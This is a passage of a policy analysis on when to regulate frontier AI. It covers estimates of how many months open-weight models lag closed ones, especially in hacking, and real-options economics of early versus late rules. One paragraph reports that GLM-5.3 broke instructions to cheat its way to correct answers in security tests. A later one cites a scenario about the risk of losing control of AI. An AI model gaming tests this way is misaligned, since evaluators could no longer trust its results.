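Bernardi and his co-authors recommend adaptation alongside rules on developers. They want frontier companies to test models with governments and outside experts before release, and then release them in stages so that society has time to adapt. The senior author, Markus Anderljung, also led the 2023 paper that argued for regulating frontier AI. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise say that both sides support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, and complain that US policymakers have not acted on them. An advocate of adaptation who opposes licences for AI models can therefore still want early rules on disclosure and testing.

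The case for adaptation has gained support as open-weight models have improved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience a separate priority, partly because misuse of open-weight models is hard to prevent. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience "the most neglected component" of defence against AI risks, though it supports a broad portfolio of measures. *Beyond the Binary* also says the window for preparation is narrow, but warns that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern advanced AI.

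One way to combine the two approaches is to make release decisions depend on how well prepared society is. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) weighs the harm society can absorb against what a model enables, who might misuse it and in what setting. A model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in three years, after defences have improved. This approach requires measuring readiness. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) tries to make that possible by defining the shocks a society might face and the capacities that would help it cope. Because people everywhere can download a published model, the decision has to consider the least prepared countries as well as the developer's own.

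The two camps still disagree about what to do when defences are not ready in time. Suppose a company has a model that could guide a novice through making a virus, and new vaccine factories will not be ready for two years. Many advocates of early standards would let a regulator block the release. Toner would support a limited delay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, but they would demand a strong justification and put most of the effort into the factories. If other developers will publish an equally capable model in four months, blocking the first company's model would cover only four months of the two years.

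## How long it takes frontier capabilities to spread

The time gained by delaying a release depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model. In 2026 that usually took several months, but published estimates range from about two to ten months. The estimates are based on different tests, and people often use the same words for quite different gaps.

### Why the leaders usually get there first

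Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the spread of AI to falling costs. Better chips provide more calculations per dollar, and better training methods require fewer calculations to reach the same performance. Training a program to label photographs in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

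Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead. For example, if a giant company, a medium-sized one and a hobbyist each have a fixed budget, an improvement in efficiency might let the giant train a model that can break into computers. Further improvements would let the medium-sized company and eventually the hobbyist do the same, but by then the giant would have models that can do much more. The newsletter Interconnects describes this pattern in the market, where the best closed models keep taking on more valuable tasks and open ones are in "perpetual catch-up".

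A giant company will therefore usually be the first to have a dangerous ability, though some dangerous abilities may come from small specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3.

The leaders' advantage also matters less once extra performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so bigger budgets have improved accuracy little since. Better models may also add little to the defence against some attacks. If a fairly good model can help someone design a toxin, a much better one may still not find the antidote.

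Pilz and colleagues hold budgets fixed only to simplify their model. In practice, the leaders' budgets have grown fastest, which extends their advantage. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023.

### What the same model would cost later

If training a model of a given ability becomes *g* times cheaper every year, then:

cost after *t* years = starting cost / *g*ᵗ

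*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better training methods alone make *g* about 6. Models from different years rarely have scores on the same benchmarks (standard tests), so the paper places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score rises with its ability along an S-shaped curve, reaching 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

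The table applies the formula to a model that costs $1 billion to train. The middle column also accounts for cheaper chips, using an estimate cited by Pilz and colleagues that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. The last column leaves out cheaper chips and uses a slower rate of progress taken from image recognition, where better methods halved the compute required every nine months.

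| Years later | Better methods, *g* = 6 | Better methods and cheaper chips, *g* ≈ 8.5 | Slower progress in methods, *g* ≈ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $167 million | $118 million | $397 million |
| 2 | $28 million | $14 million | $157 million |
| 3 | $4.6 million | $1.6 million | $63 million |

After three years, the highest figure is almost 40 times the lowest. The formula is good evidence that costs fall quickly, but it is a poor way to predict when a particular group will be able to afford a particular model.

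Followers seem to catch up faster than general progress in training methods would allow. If that progress makes training six times more efficient each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 15 months to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute behind GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, against GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the exact ratio may be wrong. Still, general progress in training methods probably does not explain all of Moonshot's saving in compute.

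### Shortcuts and obstacles

Missing know-how slows followers down. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it published details of the model's design, data and algorithms, but in 2023 it released almost no such details about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished methods to spread mainly when employees change jobs, someone leaks them, or another laboratory discovers them independently. The table also covers only the cost of the final training run, which took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a newcomer who had to repeat the experiments leading up to it would pay far more.

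Distillation helps followers catch up faster. In June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that researchers suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If they are right, that would help explain how a company with much less compute could follow so closely.

A rival can distil a model only if it can send the model questions. A company that shows a dangerous model only to a few trusted partners therefore gives rivals far less to copy than one that sells access to millions of customers. Even when a company never publishes the weights, the way it releases a model can affect how long the model's capabilities take to spread.

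Theft can remove the lag entirely. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try to steal a model. A theft gives the model to one more group, or to anyone who downloads it if the thieves post it online.

Anyone who has a model's weights still needs machines to run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than 40 times what a high-end gaming card holds. Renting machines is easier than buying them. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Almost anyone could pay for one attempt at these prices, but a thousand with GLM-5.2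 would cost $46,000, so money limits how many attacks a person can run more than who can try.

### How people measure the lag

Capability lag is how long one class of models, such as open-weight models, takes to match what the leading models could already do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the developer published the open model's weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached its level.

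By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until a follower releases a better model, and then it drops. Writers can therefore make open models look closer by quoting the lag on the day of such a release, or further behind by quoting it later.

Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead at least 5 per cent of the time. The average lag was four months. It would have been six months under another defensible rule, which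 requires the open model's main estimate to be higher. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 in March (157) and GPT-5.5 in April (162). The leading models had since reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

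Those six to seven months run up to mid-October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counting only to that planned release at the end of August gives about five months.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) got a similar figure in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* by tracking the ability to build a sophisticated attack from start to finish without human help. They describe Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, as the first model that could do this. They found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind by the end of September. Tracking a single ability is more useful than comparing overall rankings when the concern is a specific danger.

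AISI found that the lag depends on the length of the task. On 70 short hacking problems, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short problems. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going.

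A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's testing institute, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at hacking. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out after the models GLM-5.2 matched but before GLM-5.2 itself, and AISI counted them among the largest jumps it had ever observed.

Evidence is mixed on whether the lag is shrinking, as many people think it is. AISI's figure of four to seven months was down from six to ten in 2025, and Interconnects suggested in a post on Kimi K3 that a gap of six to nine months had fallen to three to five. But Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months to four. Two other comparisons differ sharply about the turn of 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap on record, 9.8 months, with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open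 models?* finds the narrowest around DeepSeek R1, one month later. Unlike V3, R1 reasoned at length before answering, which was new at the time. The lag appears to shrink if the trend starts from V3 and to grow if it starts from R1, so neither trend is a good basis for predicting next year's lag.

### Four gaps that people confuse

Most of the measurements above are of the gap between closed and open-weight models, which news stories often confuse with three other gaps.

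Release dates can understate how long a capability takes to spread, because a developer's unreleased models may be ahead of its released ones. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, about two months after announcing the similar Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 followed less than three months after Fable 5's release, but more than four months after the Mythos Preview announcement. The private period counts as part of the window before a capability spreads, because the developer can use it to warn people, but outsiders usually cannot tell how long it lasted.

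The gap between the United States and China overlaps with the gap between closed and open models, since Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, but the two gaps can differ. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese companies also keep some models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max.

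Confusing general ability with a specific capability affects how people judge predictions. In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) set this estimate beside Moonshot's release of a rival model, Kimi K3, ten weeks later. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in general ability, but Amodei had spoken only about hacking, so the comparison makes his estimate look more wrong than it was. GLM-5.3, which was released about a month after Kimi K3, is better evidence that even the low end of his estimate was slightly too long.

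Finally, capabilities spread from data centres to home computers. An August 2025 study, summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. If that also holds for hacking, a gaming computer could run a model like Mythos Preview by about April 2027, and no cloud company could check who was using it or shut it down.

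### Whether tests make followers look closer than they are

Developers can train a model to do well on a published test. *How far behind are open models?* checked for this using 17 benchmarks, nine of them public and eight with questions that developers could not see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The exact figures are uncertain because they are based on about 110 scores, but the difference is large. Epoch AI cites the same pattern as a reason its four-month average may be too low. It thinks a plausible cause is that open developers work harder to raise their public scores.

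Unusual tasks give similar results. When Epoch AI tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which few developers are likely to have trained for, open-weight models were about seven months behind. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 pieces of its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, no model was reliably good enough, but the open-weight ones struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the leading closed models handled best.

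Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a model that is closer to the frontier on general benchmarks than in hacking. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12, and it came third on Artificial Analysis's general index. In July, American and British government testers gave it 41 hacking tasks in which the most severe outcome was running any code the attacker chose on the target. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

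That result would have reassured defenders for only a few weeks. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained, in controlled practice environments, to find security flaws. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Fable 5. A developer can trail the frontier well behind in general and still catch up quickly in one dangerous skill by training for it.

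GLM-5.3's scores also need careful interpretation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security firm Irregular caught the model breaking instructions in one set of tests. But in a separate set, it succeeded at multi-stage attacks, and a real attacker would not mind if a model broke the rules.

AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do.

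Tests are least informative about biological capabilities. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But in the 2025 laboratory trial, models with excellent test scores gave novices no clear help. An open model might match the leading models on biology questions years before or years after any of them could help a novice make a virus.

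### Whether automated research widens the lead

Pilz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that if AI models become good at improving chips and algorithms, the developers with the most compute could run more and better automated researchers than anyone else. American companies would start with a large advantage. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.

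Faster progress by the leaders could make the window longer or much shorter, depending on whether followers speed up too. In early 2026, the average gap on Epoch AI's index was 8 points, or four months, so progress was about 2 points a month. If the leaders double their pace to 4 points a month and the followers stay at 2, the gap after six months is 20 points, and the followers need ten months to reach what the leaders have just built. If the followers also double their pace, by distilling the leaders' models or using open ones for their own research, the gap stays at 8 points and they reach the leaders' current level in two months.

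The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, above what the earlier trend predicted, which suggests that the leaders may be speeding up. However, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models were improving faster than closed ones. It compared them by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that they can complete half of the time. That length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open models about 4.4 months behind. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That is unlikely, because their developers probably learn much of what they know from the leaders, and their progress is likely to slow as they get closer.

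Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also train their models directly on users' feedback and dominate open models in that area. Open developers do not see most of what goes wrong when users run copies on their own machines.

### How long the window is

For hacking, the evidence best supports a lag of four to seven months between the release of a leading closed model and an open-weight model of similar ability. For other dangerous abilities, four to ten months is a reasonable range for planning, since the private tests point to a longer lag than the public ones. The lag could be as short as two or three months if a follower trains for the ability. The time before the leading model's public release adds between two weeks and several months, and people who foresee the ability before anyone builds it have longer still. Frontier abilities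 take about a year to reach home computers. Even ten months is much less than the nearly two years California took to get from SB 1047 to a law in force.

The window before frontier capabilities spread could close at once if a leading developer published its weights or thieves posted them online. Distillation shortens it more gradually. Developers can lengthen it by limiting who may use a new model and by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk. Chip restrictions might also help, but Kimi K2.5 suggests that a follower can manage with much less compute than the leader used.

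The decisions of a few Chinese companies may matter as much as the factors above. Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, the leading open-weight model would probably be American, and on Raschka's figures the lag would grow from about three months to six.

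## Which mistake is harder to undo, early rules or late ones

No government can be sure of avoiding both premature and late rules, so it matters which mistake is easier to correct. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, and their methods help clarify what each side of the AI debate has to assume.

### Waiting as an option

In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell something later, without any obligation. A real option applies the same idea to a practical decision. For example, a company that owns a copper deposit can wait to open the mine. If the price of copper then collapses, the company has avoided an expensive mistake. Option value is what the company gains by keeping the decision open until it knows more.

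In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applied this reasoning to AI bills. He argued that regulators also hold a real option, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve. The net benefit of a new rule should therefore be large enough to make up for the flexibility that regulators lose by adopting it. Rinehart added that waiting would not leave AI unregulated, since the federal government already had more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as powers to protect consumers and recall products.

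The argument for waiting works only if the option to regulate later lasts. Once a capability has spread, an agency still has its legal powers, but it can no longer use them on a few firms that control the capability. Rinehart does not discuss this. He admits that the regulator's option burdens companies, which cannot tell what rules they will face and often ask for a federal law to end the uncertainty. He also writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risk, but this is true only if someone can still act on what they detect.

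Companies might not wait while the regulator does. In standard option theory, a firm that faces large and uncertain losses delays. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why AI developers might not. Suppose two companies are racing to deploy a system that could cause a global catastrophe. If one holds back, the other goes ahead, and the cautious company still suffers any catastrophe that results. Because both bear the same loss whoever moves first, the loss doesn't affect their decision about when to move.

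### Pindyck's two irreversibilities

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, the economist Robert Pindyck (1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, and this sunk cost favours waiting. But pollution can also do permanent damage, so preventing it brings a "sunk benefit", which favours acting early.

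Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how they interact in a model where a policy can be adopted only now or in ten years. The policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at a one-off cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years everyone will learn whether the figure from then on is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. The pollutant decays by 2 per cent a year, and Pindyck discounts future costs at 4 per cent.

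It is better to wait and adopt the policy only if the damage turns out to be high than to adopt it today. Adopting it today would prevent $2.5 billion in damage, for a net gain of $500 million, so it is worthwhile under ordinary analysis. Waiting comes out another $87 million ahead, because it saves $1.330 billion in expected spending and adds $1.243 billion in expected damage.

Small changes reverse the result. If the pollutant decays by only 1 per cent a year, adopting the policy now is better by $162 million. It is also better, by $98 million, if the government could repeal the policy after ten years and recover 90 per cent of its cost. In this example, early action is worthwhile whenever the government could recover more than about three quarters of the cost.

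Greater uncertainty, however, favours waiting. If the later damage will be either nothing or $40 a ton, waiting is better by $506 million, even though the worst outcome is now worse. In the bad case, the government adopts the policy whether or not it waits. But in the good case, it would regret acting early more than before, because it would have spent $2 billion to prevent harmless emissions.

That result applies to AI only with a large caveat. In Pindyck's model, the policy would stop emissions as completely in ten years as it would today. A government that waits for proof of a dangerous AI capability may have no equally effective policy left.

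Economists also disagree about the usual direction of the effect. In Pindyck's 1998 models, more uncertainty always means more delay, though he says this depends on how irreversible policies really are, and that treating all their costs as sunk may be extreme. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, modeled both irreversibilities together and found that the answer depends on the policy's cost. A society that ignores irreversibility pollutes too little if the policy is cheap and too much if it is expensive. With the figures they considered realistic, it polluted too much.

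### What people could undo in AI

Publishing a model's weights comes close to the extreme case of permanent damage, because a computer file does not decay as Pindyck's pollutant does. The danger may still fade as defenders fix the flaws that the model can find, but such fixes will help much less if the model can guide someone through making a virus that has no vaccine.

Rules vary in how hard they are to undo. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) describe a rule the Biden administration proposed that would have made developers report safety test results and security measures to the Commerce Department. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it. If the rule had taken effect before then, the burden on companies would have been small, and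 nearly all of it would have ended with the rule.

Nuclear power is a much more worrying precedent. Winter and Bullock think that overregulation arguably kept nuclear plants from supplying cheap, clean electricity, and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution as a result. Repealing the rules now would not reverse those deaths. If strict AI rules delayed a cure for a disease, deaths during the delay would be permanent too.

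Statutes are hard to change partly because companies and officials adapt to them, as Dickinson and Frazier argue. An agency may also outlive its purpose, but it can rewrite its own rules faster than a legislature can amend a law. Market structure may be the hardest to restore. If the cost of a required licence drives small developers out of business, dropping the requirement will not bring them back, and the large companies that remain will have more power to shape the next law.

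How reversible regulation is depends on the kind of rule. A government that starts with reporting requirements can drop them later with little lasting harm. It should want much better evidence before requiring licences, because more of the harm from a mistake would remain after repeal.

### Whether people learn by waiting

Waiting has option value only if people learn something in the meantime. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a textbook, describes this trade-off for climate policy. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth more if they learn slowly and the climate might soon pass a tipping point.

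Economists have made opposite assumptions about how people learn what harm AI does. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn this simply as time passes, however widely they use the technology, and that some industries could not stop using it after a disaster. In their model, society should adopt the technology gradually and speed up as years pass without trouble. Adoption should generally be slower when the technology is improving faster, because a more powerful technology does more damage if it proves harmful.

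In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that harms appear only when people use AI. In that case, people learn nothing about the harms by waiting, and it can be worth adopting a technology that looks slightly harmful to find out whether it is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 40 per cent chance of also doing damage of 3 in each. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. If full use in the first period reveals whether the damage is real, and people can then stop, they have a 60 per cent chance of gaining 1 in the second period, which makes the average gain over both periods 0.4. If they cannot stop, full use loses an average of 0.4 over the two periods, and the best choice in Gans's model is not to adopt the system at all.

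Both assumptions are partly true of frontier models. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial produced evidence without anyone making a weapon, while users discovered step-by-step prompting only by experimenting. Gans's argument therefore supports letting people use a new model on its developer's servers, where the developer can still withdraw it, but it gives little support for publishing the weights of a potentially dangerous model, because nobody could take them back if use revealed a danger.

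### A worked example

A small model, offered only as an illustration, brings these considerations together. A rule costs *K*. There is a probability *p* that a capability is dangerous, in which case it causes damage *D*. The rule averts a share *e* of the damage if the government adopts it before diffusion, and a share *l* if the government adopts it afterwards. A government that waits learns whether the danger is real and adopts the rule only if it is. The model leaves out discounting and any harm done during the wait. The expected costs are:

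acting early: *K* + *p*(1 − *e*)*D*

waiting: *p*[*K* + (1 − *l*)*D*]

Acting early is better when:

(1 − *p*)*K* < *pD*(*e* − *l*)

The left side is the expected waste from adopting a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, and the right side is the extra damage that adopting the rule early is expected to prevent.

Suppose the rule costs $10 billion, the damage would be $1,000 billion, and the chance that the danger is real is 5 per cent. The left side is then 9.5 and the right side is 50(*e* − *l*), so acting early is better only if delay reduces the share of damage averted by more than 19 percentage points (*e* − *l* > 0.19). The table assumes that an early rule averts 40 per cent of the damage.

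| Damage averted by a late rule | Expected cost of acting early | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $40 billion | $20.5 billion | Waiting |
| 30% | $40 billion | $35.5 billion | Waiting |
| 5% | $40 billion | $48 billion | Acting early |

The top row is roughly what Dean Ball hoped for in 2024, when he expected evidence to produce much better laws. In the bottom row, the capability has spread so widely that even a well-designed law does little. A rule on publishing weights belongs near the bottom, since it cannot affect a model that is already public. Screening synthetic gene orders would work almost as well after the capability spreads as before. The reasons to start screening early are that it is cheap and that an attack might come during the wait, a risk the formula does not include.

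The middle row shows that delay can do some damage and still be the better choice. But the calculation is based on the government always recognising a real danger in time to adopt the late rule. If the chance of that is only 50%, the expected cost of waiting rises from $35.5 billion to $42.75 billion, and acting early becomes the better choice.

The case for acting early is also stronger if the rule is easy to repeal. If the government could recover half of *K* after finding no danger, the gap needed between *e* and *l* would fall from 19 percentage points to 9.5. If it could recover 90 per cent, the gap needed would be about 2 points. A law with an expiry date might make such a recovery possible, if legislators let it expire and companies have not already spent most of the money.

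The model's result depends heavily on *p*, the number people know least about. In the bottom row, the two choices are equally good when *p* is about 2.8 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 2 per cent should wait, and someone who puts it at 4 per cent should act, although they may agree about everything else and neither could prove the other wrong.

### Choosing by the worst case

One response is to decide without using *p*. Under a rule called maximin, a government picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Law professor Matthew Tokson defended this approach in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024). He was answering writers who thought governments should not act on the risk of human extinction from AI because nobody could estimate it reliably. He replied that governments already act on risks from climate change and pandemics that they cannot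 calculate precisely. He argued that they may reasonably prepare for the worst when a new technology creates a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm".

In the bottom row of the table, the worst outcome of acting early is a loss of $610 billion, which is the cost of the rule plus the 60 per cent of the damage it does not avert. The worst outcome of waiting is a loss of $960 billion. Acting early is therefore the maximin choice.

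The problem with maximin is that it would recommend the early rule even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. It would also do so if a late rule averted 39 per cent of the damage instead of 5, because the worst outcome would cost $610 billion with the early rule and $620 billion with the late one. Compared with never having a rule, maximin would justify spending up to $400 billion on one. Applied to every imaginable disaster, it could justify almost any precaution.

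Comparing worst cases can also justify opposite precautions. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If so, restricting it could also end in catastrophe, and comparing worst cases can't show whether to restrict it. They make a similar objection to the argument that extinction is an infinite loss and so outweighs any finite benefit. They doubt that the risks of AI are "more infinite" than its benefits, or that restrictions in democracies would reduce the overall risk while authoritarian states carried on developing AI.

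Tokson avoids the most absurd results by requiring that the risk be more than trivial, and he accepts that the benefits lost to regulation might outweigh the harms prevented. Other versions of the precautionary principle have similar limits. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment, says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. But judging whether a risk is trivial or a measure is cost-effective requires some idea of the probability of harm.

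Tokson believes that experts can roughly estimate the probability of an extinction scenario by splitting it into steps and looking for precedents for each. Such estimates are a better basis for policy than maximin. If everyone's estimates for a danger fell between 3 and 20 per cent, a government in the bottom row could act early without deciding who was right. It would have to choose whom to believe if the estimates ran from 0.1 to 20 per cent, and using maximin would only hide that choice.

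### Keeping both options open

*Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, which Winter directs, proposes a middle course between early and late rules. It argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well. Winter and Bullock want governments to require companies to report on their models and publish safety information. They also want governments to protect whistleblowers, fund government testing, and help agencies and allied countries share what they learn. Independent auditors would later check what companies report. Winter and Bullock expect all this to take years, so a government that started only when the danger was obvious would probably be too late.

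Suppose, in the worked example, that spending $1 billion on preparation now let the government act sooner, so that a late rule averted 25 per cent of the damage instead of 5 per cent. The total expected cost would be $39 billion, compared with $48 billion for waiting unprepared and $40 billion for acting early. But preparation is worth this much only if it helps officials act before a model's weights are published, because it cannot bring them back afterwards.

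Winter and Bullock go too far when they write that governments should devote "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to preparation. They reason that AI could matter so much that even a small chance of improving the outcome would justify any realistic commitment of resources. This argument has the same weakness as maximin, since it could justify nearly any project that might help. Preparation is also limited by expertise, because few people know how to test frontier models and they cannot work on everything at once.

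A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when models cross a capability threshold. In the worked example, such a rule would cost nothing if the danger never appeared. If it always took effect in time, it would avert as much damage as an ordinary early rule, and its expected cost would be $30.5 billion. But if it took effect in time in only half the cases where the danger was real, the expected cost would be slightly over $40 billion, no better than acting early.

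It is hard to choose a threshold that works that reliably. Winter and Bullock's example is SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, though they concede that this gives unelected officials a good deal of power. An agency can correct an outdated number, but that would not answer Leicht's objection that developers may train models to score just below a test's threshold.

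The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has applied the conditional approach to AI models that do AI research, which might bring on other dangers much sooner. Its report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), proposes thresholds for the research activities most likely to cause severe harm. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from those activities into safety research, defences or products for customers. Development could continue, perhaps faster than today. For the near term, Fist and colleagues favour measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger proved small.

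Their plan is looser than a law that takes effect automatically. They want the government to draw up guidelines with companies and outside experts, but they do not ask anyone to commit to following them. If a threshold were crossed, officials would only consider a response. This leaves more flexibility, but officials would have to make another decision in the middle of an emergency. A company that expects them to hesitate also has less reason to prepare.

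Even an automatic rule has to specify what happens after a model crosses the threshold. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a government that promises both to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. In this scenario, the most advanced model would pose about 57 times the permitted risk without further safety research. Reducing that risk to the ceiling would take at least 17 months, even if the company used all its computing power for safety. Development may last no more than 30 months in total, so the government would have to break one of its promises if safety research proved less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. The figures come from forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces this risk.

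Regulators can avoid fixing everything in advance by setting a limit that changes with the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as information arrives. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. If it stays below the cap, it does so to learn more before taking an irreversible step, and that caution also benefits society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy later, which matters for a government that might otherwise back down. But the proof concerns one company that the regulator can stop, and does not cover a second developer, perhaps abroad, who copies the technology.

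## Whether rules arrive in time and bind later developers

Early standards work only if they take effect before a dangerous capability spreads and keep reducing harm after it does. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws for developers of very capable general-purpose models, so there is now a record to examine.

### How long legislation takes

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act uses much of the same wording but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

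The EU's AI Act demands more of developers of the most capable models, who must test their models, reduce the risks they find and protect the models from theft. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission can obtain access to a model, order corrective measures and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

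| Law | Introduced | Signed | Duties begin | Months from introduction to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 |
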